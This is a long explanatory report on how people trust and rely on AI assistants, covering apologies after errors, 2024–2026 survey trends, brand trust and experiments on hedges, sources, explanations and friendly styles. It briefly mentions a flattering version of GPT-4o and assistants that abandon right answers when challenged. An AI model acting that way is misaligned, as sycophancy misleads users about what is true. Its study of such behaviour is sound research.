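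It isn't obvious which kind an AI assistant is. It talks like a person, but when participants in *Who's Sorry Now* were asked about chatbots' human qualities, about two-thirds of the comments stressed that chatbots lack emotions, consciousness or similar qualities. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether an assistant would regain more trust by blaming a bad web page or by blaming itself.

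### From one conversation to a company's statement

A company that publicly explains an error could restore trust among the users who complained but reduce it among people who never saw the error. The statement addresses millions of people, most of them in the second group, and may be their first evidence that something was wrong. A chatbot's apology, by contrast, goes to one person, who usually knows about the error already.

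An apology from a chatbot also differs from one from the company behind it. A chatbot can apologize without changing in any way, while a company can repair the product, pay compensation and face consequences for a false statement. But the company also has a commercial motive to make the problem look small, and readers often can't check what it says.

The experiments with the accountant resemble a company's statement more than the chatbot studies do, in that the students had not suffered from the faulty tax return and, in the first experiment, had only an accusation and the accountant's reply. An apology worked best when the failure was one of ability, which is how a company presents its failure when it blames a bug. If it blames a deliberate decision, the failure may look more like one of honesty, and an apology may achieve less.

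Research on organisations in general partly supports the comparison. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi cite evidence that apologies restore less trust after moral failures than after poor performance, and that mentioning changes in procedure makes an organisation seem more sincere. Fuoli and colleagues note that crisis communication researchers have generally regarded apology as the best way to restore a company's image, but that denial sometimes works better in experiments on trust between individuals. *An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six approaches and found apology and denial the most effective with customers.

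These findings suggest that an AI company would do better to admit an error and make a specific change than to say nothing. They don't show how large the benefit would be, or whether it would last after the next public error. A company could measure the benefit by showing different statements to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing how much each group relied on the assistant afterwards.

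### Repair without improvement

An apology can restore some trust even when nothing else has improved. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot that delivered building materials and counted bricks. When it failed, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Ratings of interaction and communication accounted for most of the recovery, but ratings of competence also partly recovered, even though an apology is not evidence of competence.

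Drew's self-correction had a similar problem. Participants took it as a sign that the chatbot could find and fix its mistakes, but the researchers had planned both the error and the correction. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* also cites an experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues in which agents that corrected their own errors seemed more capable than agents that made none. If that holds for AI assistants, people could trust an assistant more because it made an error and corrected it.

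Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a user can't tell which ones. After a public error, the user accepts only half of the answers, about 40 right and 10 wrong. If a well-written apology then raises that share to 80%, the user accepts about 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so they benefit from 24 more right answers but also act on 6 more wrong ones. If the company had instead raised the assistant's accuracy to 90% without regaining any trust, the user would have accepted about 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones.

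The apology leaves the user better off only if the harm from a false answer is less than four times the benefit of a correct one. That may be true of restaurant recommendations, where a mistake means a disappointing dinner, but is unlikely for drug doses.

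## Have years of public errors changed what people expect and do?

Four years of public errors haven't stopped people from using AI assistants, and most regular American users trust the answers at least somewhat. Americans have become more negative about AI in general, but no survey shows that false answers are the reason.

### Use is growing, and users are more trusting than non-users

*Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), based on a survey of 5,119 people, found that 49% of American adults used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot in February 2026, compared with 33% in August 2024. The full results (Pew Research Center, 2026) show that the question changed from "Have you ever used" a chatbot to "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could answer yes to the first but no to the second, so use may have grown by more than 16 points.

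More people also use assistants for health questions and news. In a May survey of 2,480 American adults by KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, 29% said they used AI for health information or advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Worldwide, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report. That survey, of nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets in January and February 2026, found no growth in the United States (6%) or Britain (4%), as Tobitt notes in *Publishing trends for 2026* (2026).

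People who use AI assistants trust them much more than people who don't. In November 2025 the research organization NORC asked 1,090 American adults, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 5% had a lot of trust, 45% had some, and the other half had little or none. Among people who used AI daily in their personal lives, 80% had at least some trust, compared with 20% of those who never did.

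The same gap appears for news and health. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. KFF (2026) surveyed 1,343 American adults in February and March about how far they trusted AI tools to provide reliable health information. Of those who had used AI for physical health questions in the past year, 69% trusted it at least a fair amount, compared with 18% of everyone else.

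Low overall trust figures largely reflect the opinions of non-users. Only 20% of the Reuters Institute's respondents trusted news from chatbots, but nine in ten respondents didn't use chatbots for news.

Few pollsters have asked more than once whether people trust AI answers. KFF put the share of all adults who trusted AI for health information at 29% in 2024, and its 2026 figures imply about 33%. Trust hardly changed, while monthly use of AI for health rose by 12 points.

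People have become more confident that they can spot errors. In 2024, KFF found that 42% of adults felt at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether information from chatbots was true. In May 2026, when KFF asked only about health information, 56% did. Among people who used AI for health at least monthly, 69% did.

People who get news from chatbots seem less sure that they can tell what is true. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in Pew's August 2026 survey of 5,166 American adults, 57% of those who ever got news from chatbots encountered inaccurate information at least sometimes. Only 29% found it easy to tell what was true, while 36% found it difficult and 34% weren't sure, according to *Tuesday, December 8, 2026* (Plainspoke, 2026), a news digest. The difference from KFF's results may partly come from the questions, since being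 "somewhat confident" is a lower standard than finding something easy. Neither organization tested whether people could actually tell what was true.

### Trust in an answer, a company or AI's effect on society

Someone can trust an assistant's answer about a recipe, distrust the company that made the assistant, and expect AI to harm society. NORC found that 39% of people with at least some trust in information from AI still expected AI to make society worse over the next 20 years.

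Press reports often merge these opinions. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) supports its statement that "Americans are skeptical of AI chatbots" with Pew's finding that 40% expect AI to have a negative impact on society, compared with 16% who expect a positive one. Those respondents may have been thinking about jobs or privacy. The article also reports that 56% of people who use AI for health each month are confident they can tell true from false, but KFF's 56% figure is for all adults.

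Polls that ask about AI companies directly find little trust in them. In a CNN poll published in June 2026, 69% of Americans trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, describes a survey of 1,048 American adults on 6 May. Only 13% agreed that AI companies are upfront about their products' limitations and risks, and the same share agreed that they respond quickly when their products cause harm. Detailed accounts of errors, such as Anthropic's, don't seem to have given the industry a reputation for candour.

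The table compares the American trends. The question about companies was how much confidence people had in them "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly".

| What people said | Source | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| They use AI chatbots | Pew Research Center | 33% (August 2024) | 49% (February 2026) |
| They trust AI search summaries at least some (people who have seen them) | Pew, reported by Plainspoke | 53% (2025) | 58% (August 2026) |
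| They have little or no confidence in US companies | Pew Research Center | 59% (August 2024) | 59% (February 2026) |
| They do not trust AI at all | Laughlin | 27% (August 2025) | 36% (May 2026) |
| AI will make society worse | NORC | 51% (August 2025) | 54% (November 2025) |

Trust in search summaries rose by five points, and over roughly the same period the share of people who "do not trust AI at all" rose by nine. The second question didn't specify what AI would be trusted to do. The figure in Laughlin's heading, "Nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI", includes the 27% who trust it "a little".

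The overall share with little or no confidence in companies held steady at 59% between 2024 and 2026, but it fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

### Did well-known errors move the numbers?

Morning Consult continuously asks people whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing". Net trust is the share who trust a brand a lot or some, minus the share who trust it not much or not at all. The table shows how net trust changed in the United States between April 2025 and April 2026, and how many people had no opinion by the end.

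| Brand | Change in net trust (points) | No opinion | Best-known problem during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +6.0 | 47% | Misleading health answers in Google's AI Overviews |
| Anthropic | +1.4 | 73% | Bugs that made Claude's answers worse |
| OpenAI | −2.2 | 44% | The flattering version of GPT-4o |
| Perplexity | −5.4 | 68% | No error as well known as Grok's |
| xAI | −5.5 | 80% | Grok's claims about South Africa |

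xAI lost the most trust, as one would expect if public errors were responsible. But Perplexity lost almost as much without a comparable scandal, and four in five Americans had no opinion of xAI. People who did have one may have been judging its owner, Elon Musk.

Some of these changes could also be due to chance. Morning Consult reports surveying between 700 and 5,000 people a month per brand and country. For a brand with Gemini's ratings, sampling error alone could shift a year-on-year change by nearly 3 points with the largest samples and about 7 with the smallest. The small changes for OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore weak evidence that opinion changed.

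Average net trust in ten leading AI brands rose from about 6 at the start of 2025 to 12 in October. During those months Apple suspended its false news alerts, OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o, and Grok made its claims about South Africa. Trust might have risen even faster without these episodes, but the timing doesn't suggest that errors drove trust in the industry as a whole.

By April 2026 the average had fallen to 8.5. Laughlin notes that the decline began during a wave of bad news about layoffs, deepfakes, privacy, and chatbots' effects on mental health, but doesn't test whether any of these caused it.

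Politics probably explains part of the decline. Among Democrats, average net trust fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. Axios (2026) reports a similar split in its annual poll of corporate reputations, where OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Both groups use the same ChatGPT, so its false answers are unlikely to explain why their opinions diverged.

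Gemini was the only one of the ten brands with a large gain in trust, despite the errors in AI Overviews. It also became more popular with users. YouGov (2026) asked Americans who had used generative AI in the past 30 days which tool they preferred. Between February and July, while the press reported Oumi's analysis, the "disregard" bug and the Munich ruling, Gemini's share rose by 6.8 points and ChatGPT's fell by 5.9 points. ChatGPT still led over the whole period, with 33.7% to Gemini's 18.2%.

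Even the health errors did no visible harm to Gemini. The Guardian reported the misleading liver-test ranges in January. That month, Morning Consult ran a survey measuring whether people associate a brand with a need more often than its size would predict. Over the next four months, Gemini's lead on health information grew from 8 to 11 points, according to Pink in *Gemini Is No Longer Competing with ChatGPT for the Same Lane*.

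One possible reason is that people don't connect the two products, since the summaries are labelled "AI Overview" and many readers may not know that Gemini writes them. Trust in Gemini also had more room to grow than trust in ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that 18% of people in six countries trusted Gemini and 29% trusted ChatGPT. YouGov adds that Google was promoting Gemini heavily in 2026. The model behind the summaries had also become more accurate.

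Pew's question about search summaries is more directly about AI Overviews, the product that made the errors, although it also covers other search engines. Trust rose from 53% to 58%, so the errors probably did not cause a large, lasting loss of trust. A general rise in trust could still have offset a smaller loss.

### Where trust is rising and where it is falling

Morning Consult published figures on how trust changed in 15 countries between April 2025 and April 2026. Net trust in ChatGPT rose in 12 of them, including Indonesia (by 11 points), India (9.9) and Brazil (8.2). It fell in the United States (by 1.4 points), Canada (3.1) and Australia (6.5). Trust in Gemini rose in all 15, from half a point in Canada to 31 points in Vietnam.

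Laughlin's summary of this as trust rising "outside the Anglosphere" is only roughly right. Trust in both products also rose in Britain, by 4.6 points. Across the 28 countries where Morning Consult measures trust in ChatGPT, net scores range from 3 in Canada to 80 in Nigeria. Sweden and the Netherlands score about 10, lower than the United States at 18.

People in Indonesia and Australia use much the same ChatGPT, so its errors can't by themselves explain why trust rose in one country and fell in the other. Differences in news coverage, politics or typical uses might explain it. Assistants may also have improved more in languages they used to handle badly, though these surveys didn't measure that.

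People use chatbots for news more in countries where trust in them is higher. Differences in trust statistically account for 81% of the variation in use across the Reuters Institute's markets, according to a chart in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026). In Britain, only 6% of people trust chatbots' answers about news, and use is among the lowest. Levels of trust are harder to compare between countries than changes in trust, because people in some places tend to answer any survey more favourably.

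British users also have a lower opinion of assistants' accuracy than American users. YouGov (2026) found that the share of American users who think ChatGPT gives accurate information is 30.3 points higher than the share who think it gives inaccurate information. In Britain the difference is 7.3 points.

### Why people use assistants they don't fully trust

Speed is one reason people use AI for health information. Of the Americans who had done so, 65% told KFF in early 2026 that wanting quick or immediate information was a major reason, while only 18% said a major reason was that the information seemed as reliable as a health care provider's. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider.

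People also ask chatbots many questions that matter too little to require much trust. In KFF's 2024 survey, 54% of adults trusted chatbots at least a fair amount on practical tasks such as cooking, compared with 29% on health and 19% on politics. But low stakes can't fully explain why people use chatbots without much trust, because use for health has grown quickly too.

People can also rely on assistants without fully trusting them if they check important answers. Among people who had used AI for physical health advice, 58% said they followed up with a doctor or other provider. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often clicked through to the original sources.

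The Decoder reports a much lower figure, that "only 4 percent regularly click through", directly after a figure for users. But the 4% is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news. Both figures are self-reported and may overstate how often people check, given how rarely users click on the sources in AI Overviews.

Personal experience may count for more than news about other people's bad answers. KFF found that 92% of people who had used AI for physical health questions were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, although only 19% were very satisfied. Some may have been satisfied with wrong answers because they never discovered the errors. In a Morning Consult survey, people also trusted themselves more than AI companies to use AI responsibly, with net scores of +16 for "yourself" and −14 for AI companies.

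Use can also become a habit. Pink reports that people's average emotional connection to Gemini fell from 3.80 to 3.35 on a seven-point scale over four months, while active use rose slightly. This suggests that people can use an assistant more without feeling warmer towards it, though emotional connection isn't the same as trust.

People often use an AI assistant without deciding to, because it is built into something they already use. By August 2026, 77% of American adults came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*), up from 65% a year earlier (Pew Research Center, *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*). In Pew's February survey, 60% said they read such summaries and 49% said they used chatbots, so at least 11% of adults read the summaries but did not say they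 used chatbots.

Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots. Of the Americans who don't use them, 45% told Pew that a major reason was not trusting chatbots to give accurate information. More cited a lack of interest (60%) or concern about their personal information (54%).

### What would show cause and effect?

NORC suggests that familiarity with AI "appears to build confidence". This is plausible, but people who already trust AI may simply be more likely to use it, and people who lose trust may stop. Suppose 70 of an assistant's 100 users trust it, and 10 of the other 30 stop using it after a false answer. Trust among the remaining users rises from 70% to 78%, although nobody has become more trusting.

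National averages can also hide damage to trust. If a fifth of the public hears about an error and their net trust in the brand falls by 10 points, the national figure falls by only 2. Even monthly surveys of 5,000 people could easily miss a change that small.

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help. Pew, which already draws its respondents from a standing panel, could ask them which errors they had encountered or heard about, then compare how their trust and use had changed. This would show whether people who distrust assistants had stopped using them or had never started.

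Companies that track brands daily could study individual incidents. After the Guardian's report on health summaries, for example, Morning Consult could have compared the change in Gemini's British ratings with the change in ChatGPT's, and repeated the comparison in countries where the story received little coverage. If Gemini's ratings fell relative to ChatGPT's only where people had heard the story, that would be fairly good evidence that the story caused the drop.

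An experiment would provide even stronger evidence. Researchers could recruit regular users of an assistant, show a randomly chosen half an account of a real error, and record everyone's use for several weeks with their consent. If both groups used the assistant equally but the informed group checked more answers, reading about the error would have changed how people use the assistant in a way that current usage surveys can't detect.

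## When should a person rely on an assistant, and what helps them judge?

Surveys show that more people use AI assistants than before, but not whether people use them well. That depends on which answers people act on. Someone who could accept every right answer and reject every wrong one would gain from even a mediocre assistant. Nobody can do this perfectly, so researchers study how well people do it and what helps them improve.

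### What counts as appropriate reliance

*Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Lee and See, 2004) defined trust as an attitude towards a system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes how research has since shifted its focus from attitudes towards behaviour. One reason is that people may trust a system mainly because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right.

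Someone with perfectly calibrated trust may know that an assistant is right 90% of the time but still not know which answers to reject. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed a definition based on individual pieces of advice, under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A user accepts 4 of the 10 wrong answers and rejects 9 of the 90 right ones. Then

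overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers = 4/10 = 40%

underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers = 9/90 = 10%

The user decided correctly on 87 answers, accepting 81 right ones and rejecting 6 wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have decided correctly on 90.

| User | Right calls out of 100 | Overreliance | Underreliance | Right answers accepted minus wrong answers accepted |
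|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user above | 87 | 40% | 10% | 90% − 40% = 50 points |
| Accepts everything | 90 | 100% | 0% | 100% − 100% = 0 points |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% − 0% = 0 points |

The last column shows how well each user tells right answers from wrong ones. The person who accepts everything can't do this at all, and scores 90 only because the assistant does. If the assistant got worse, their score would drop too, and they wouldn't notice.

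Accepting every answer may still be a sensible policy. It gives the first user 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. If they look up the truth whenever they reject an answer, they end up with 96 right and 4 wrong, which is clearly better. But if they go without an answer whenever they reject one, they end up with 81 right and 4 wrong. They lose nine right answers to avoid six wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good.

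Measures of overreliance and underreliance also don't account for what the user would have answered without the assistant. Agreeing with a right answer shows little if the user already knew it. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them change their answers. About half of the studies use two measures designed for this procedure. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's mistakes that they correct when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of their right answers that they keep when the AI is wrong.

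Suppose the user above had first answered the questions alone and got 50 of the 90 that the assistant answered correctly. The assistant could then have corrected 40 mistakes, but it corrected only 31 because the user rejected nine of its right answers. Relative AI reliance is 31/40, or 78%, so the user missed more than a fifth of the available help, which an underreliance of 10% does not show. If the user had also known 6 of the 10 answers that the assistant got wrong, and kept 5 of them, relative self-reliance would be 5/6, or 83%. A person who accepts everything scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

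These measures suit a laboratory better than ordinary life. People usually ask an assistant because they have no answer yet, and the reply is often partly right. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how to score reliance on partly right answers.

### When is an answer worth checking?

A user who can't tell whether an answer is right can check it, but checking takes time. It is worth doing when

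*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *C* is the cost of checking.

Suppose two friends disagree about the year a film came out and ask an assistant. The answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a search would reveal an error 90% of the time, and relying on a wrong answer would cause 50 cents' worth of embarrassment. The expected benefit of checking is 0.10 × 0.90 × $0.50, or 4.5 cents. If the search takes one of them a minute, and that person values their time at $15 an hour, it costs 25 cents, so they should accept the answer without checking. Checking would be worthwhile only if the answer had more than about a 56% chance of being wrong.

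Someone might instead ask whether a new medicine is safe with one they already use. Suppose the assistant is more reliable here, with a 2% chance of being wrong, that a pharmacist would catch the error 95% of the time, and that the harm would be equivalent to losing $10,000. Checking is then worth 0.02 × 0.95 × $10,000, or $190, while a ten-minute phone call costs $2.50. The call is worth making unless the assistant gets fewer than about one in 3,800 such questions wrong.

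The amounts are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Stakes can differ by a factor of thousands, while error rates and the cost of checking usually differ by much less, so the stakes should usually decide whether to check. People seem to do this to some extent. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people are less likely to accept bad advice when a mistake would matter, such as sending a boss an unprofessional email, than when it wouldn't, such as misjudging the mood of a tweet.

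The chance of finding the error, *d*, is easy to overlook. It is close to zero if the source repeats the same falsehood, as the fictional oil company's website did. Some checks also do damage by persuading people to give up a right answer. If *f* is the chance of that happening and *M* is the resulting loss, the rule becomes

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M* > *C*

When the assistant is usually right, the harm from losing right answers can outweigh the benefit of correcting wrong ones. Objecting to an answer in the chat carries this risk, because assistants often change right answers when challenged.

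To use the rule, a person also has to estimate *p*. The kind of question is a better guide to *p* than the tone of the answer, so the estimate should be higher for a question about obscure dates, references or recent news than for one about the capital of France.

### Why people check less as errors become rarer

The rule predicts that people will check less as assistants improve, because *p* falls while checking takes as much effort as before. Checking also becomes less rewarding. Someone who checks five answers a day and catches every error will find one every two days on average if 10% of answers are wrong, but only one every 20 days if 1% are wrong. At that rate, checking may feel pointless.

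It would be reasonable for the friends arguing about a film to give up. The problem arises when someone used to accepting answers about films accepts an answer about medicines just as readily. People may also become worse at spotting errors if they stop practising the task themselves. Raees and Papangelis note that studies rarely measure this loss of skill.

If users check an assistant's answers less as it improves, a fast enough decline in checking can cancel out the improvement. Suppose an assistant gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and a user checks half of them all, so 50 errors get through. If the assistant improves until only 50 answers are wrong and the user stops checking, 50 errors still get through.

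This argument is about incentives and habits, and there is little direct evidence on whether it describes users of AI assistants. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies measure reliance in single sessions and rarely follow how it develops. In several of the main experiments on assistants, the AI was also wrong half the time. Researchers set the error rate that high to collect enough reactions to errors, so participants never get the long run of right answers that would make them complacent.

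### Does "I'm not sure" help?

If users can't judge how likely an answer is to be correct, an assistant could tell them when it is unsure. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested this with 404 American adults who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. The first group saw only plain answers. For the second, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and for the third, half began with an impersonal one ("It's unclear, but it seems…"). A fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

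The table shows the estimated share of final answers that were right.

| Group | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with "It's unclear, but…" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly increased overall accuracy. They reduced overreliance from 67% to 52% without making people reject more right answers, although this breakdown was exploratory. People shown impersonal hedges also did better than those shown none, but not significantly.

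People without AI did best, but that result depends on how often the AI was wrong. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, about 83% of their final answers would be right even without hedges, compared with about 77% without AI. On these figures, the AI starts to help once it is right about three-quarters of the time.

The hedges didn't indicate whether an answer was right, because the researchers had attached them equally often to right and wrong answers. The hedges helped partly by making people more careful in general. People in the first-person group did better than the unhedged group even on wrong answers without a hedge (44% right compared with 33%). General caution helps when half of the answers are wrong, but it would help less with a more accurate assistant.

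Impersonal hedges raised the share of right final answers from 33% to 48% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 95% to 83% when the AI was right. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, these results suggest that a hedge helps only when the answer has less than roughly a 57% chance of being right, so hedging every slightly doubtful answer would do more harm than good. Where a false answer is much more harmful than a missed right one, hedging makes sense at higher levels of confidence.

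How much people rely on an answer depends heavily on how the assistant words its confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% that began "I am certain it's". The figure for the plain "I would answer it's" was 68%, so people relied less on "pretty sure" answers than on answers with no stated confidence. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. Small differences between phrases therefore mean little, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance.

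First-person hedges worked best, but companies have a reason to avoid them. People who saw these hedges were less willing to use the system in future, scoring 2.9 out of 5 compared with 3.3 in the group without hedges. One called it "very non-committal". Their beliefs about the system's trustworthiness hardly changed.

### Explanations and sources

Assistants usually add supporting details to their answers, which could help users spot mistakes or simply make the answers more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by several of the same researchers, tested this with 308 American adults. Each got eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three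 links to sources.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The difference in the first row is negative because the researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers and discouraged people from looking further. After a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% said they would probably ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when the answer came with an explanation.

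An explanation of this kind gives reasons to think the answer is right, but may not show how the model reached it. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning can give people unjustified confidence in its output. Users can also mistake a long or fluent answer for an accurate one, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. One remedy is to make the explanation sound only as confident as the model is. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which this narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy.

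Adding sources was the only change in the table that increased acceptance of right answers while reducing acceptance of wrong ones. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and 45 clicked in every task that offered links. When people opened a source, they took about a minute longer and were right 60% of the time, compared with 49% when they didn't. More careful people may be more likely both to click and to be right, so opening sources may not explain the whole 11-point difference.

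The sources were also real, relevant and generally accurate, which users can't always expect. Oumi found that AI Overviews often cited pages that did not support them. Links can also reassure people who don't open them. Participants were more confident in their final answers when Theta listed sources, even when its answer was wrong. A product with many links to pages that don't support its claims could therefore still reassure users without giving them the benefit of good sources.

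Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One answered yes to the question about Brazil, but gave the country's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes the share just under half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. This fits earlier evidence that contradictions make people rely less on an assistant, but the questions with contradictory explanations may have differed in other ways too. No right answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would make someone reject a right answer.

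### Disclaimers, highlights and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways to make people more careful with a language model's advice. One kept a disclaimer on the screen, and another highlighted the parts of the advice where the model's confidence was low. The third replaced the answer with advice that only implied it, so people had to work out the conclusion themselves.

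On logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance, reducing both overreliance and underreliance. Highlighting and implied answers helped people resist bad advice, but they also seemed to make people follow good advice less often, although that drop wasn't significant. On a second task, estimating numbers, none of the three significantly improved appropriate reliance.

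The disclaimer's success is surprising because the evidence for general warnings is weak. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. A disclaimer may work better when it is new and addresses the specific task than when people have seen it hundreds of times. But the first disclaimer worked on only one of the two tasks in its study, so a company can't assume that its own disclaimer helps.

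Highlighting and implied answers make people rely less on the AI in general, which looks like progress if you count only the wrong answers that people accept. Advice to "be sceptical of AI" has the same problem. Blanchard and colleagues cite another experiment in which interventions that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI overall without reducing the influence of specific false claims.

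### Friendly assistants and clarifying questions

Features that make an assistant more pleasant can also change how people treat its answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right on half of them. The chatbot wrote neutrally to some participants and gave others the same answers with emojis, the phrase "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could use other websites and AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

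The friendly style roughly doubled the estimated odds that a person would agree with the chatbot, both when its answer was wrong (2.1 times the odds) and when it was right (1.9 times). Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the effect for right answers only just missed significance. The more likely interpretation is that friendliness makes people agree more often whether or not the chatbot is right. It did not measurably change how often people got the answer right, and only seven participants mentioned it when they explained how they decided what to trust.

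Many assistants now ask clarifying questions before they answer, which can improve the answers because people often leave out what they want. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these questions also change how carefully people read the answers. In the study, 180 people were given everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of firm requirements. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person received three plans, two of which each broke one requirement, for example by scheduling installation in two weeks when the deadline was one.

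| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but did not report trusting the assistant more. A company that measured only trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

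The gap between acceptance rates for correct and faulty plans was almost the same in both groups (22 and 24 points). Clarifying questions therefore seem to have made people more willing to accept a plan without changing how well they judged it. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences. People who weren't asked questions got plans based on randomly chosen preferences, so they had more reason to ask for changes. They named the actual fault in 38% of faulty plans, compared with 30% for those who had answered questions, but the difference was not significant.

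More worryingly, people who answered questions named the fault 23% of the time when it was in a part of the plan that a question had dealt with, compared with 37% when it was elsewhere. Someone who has told an assistant they want to install a lock themselves, and sees that the plan respects this, may assume the plan also gets the deadline right.

False facts were even harder to spot than broken requirements. In a pilot study, 21 people each reviewed one plan with a broken requirement and one with a factual error. Six found the broken requirement, but only one found the factual error, although they could open the sources with one click.

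### Who checks, and does it help?

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking is mostly a personal habit. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere, and whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on checking. But the six questions were all about obscure facts and carried the same small reward, 10 pence, so someone following the rule for checking might also have checked all of them or none. An experiment that mixed trivial and serious questions would better test whether people check selectively.

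Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict more right answers, but the researchers had built the questions around misleading search results, so this doesn't mean that searching the web is useless. One question was which non-primates were first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of elephants became more famous, and several websites wrongly say that it came first.

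Yazan and colleagues suggest using other AI tools to verify a chatbot's answer, but their own analysis gives this advice little support. People who generally used other AI tools were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used them more than usual. The advantage may therefore come from other differences between people who use several tools and people who don't. Another assistant may also repeat the same mistake if it draws on the same misleading pages.

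People who were more familiar with AI terms tended to answer correctly more often when the chatbot was wrong, but they didn't tend to check more. They may be better at weighing what they find, although the evidence is correlational.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance in the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used an assistant to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. They had planted plausible errors in the assistant's answers. People who let more of these errors into their final work tended to skip the task instructions, copy whole sections and keep returning to the assistant's answer. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the false answer. People who let fewer errors through read the task carefully first and edited what they pasted.

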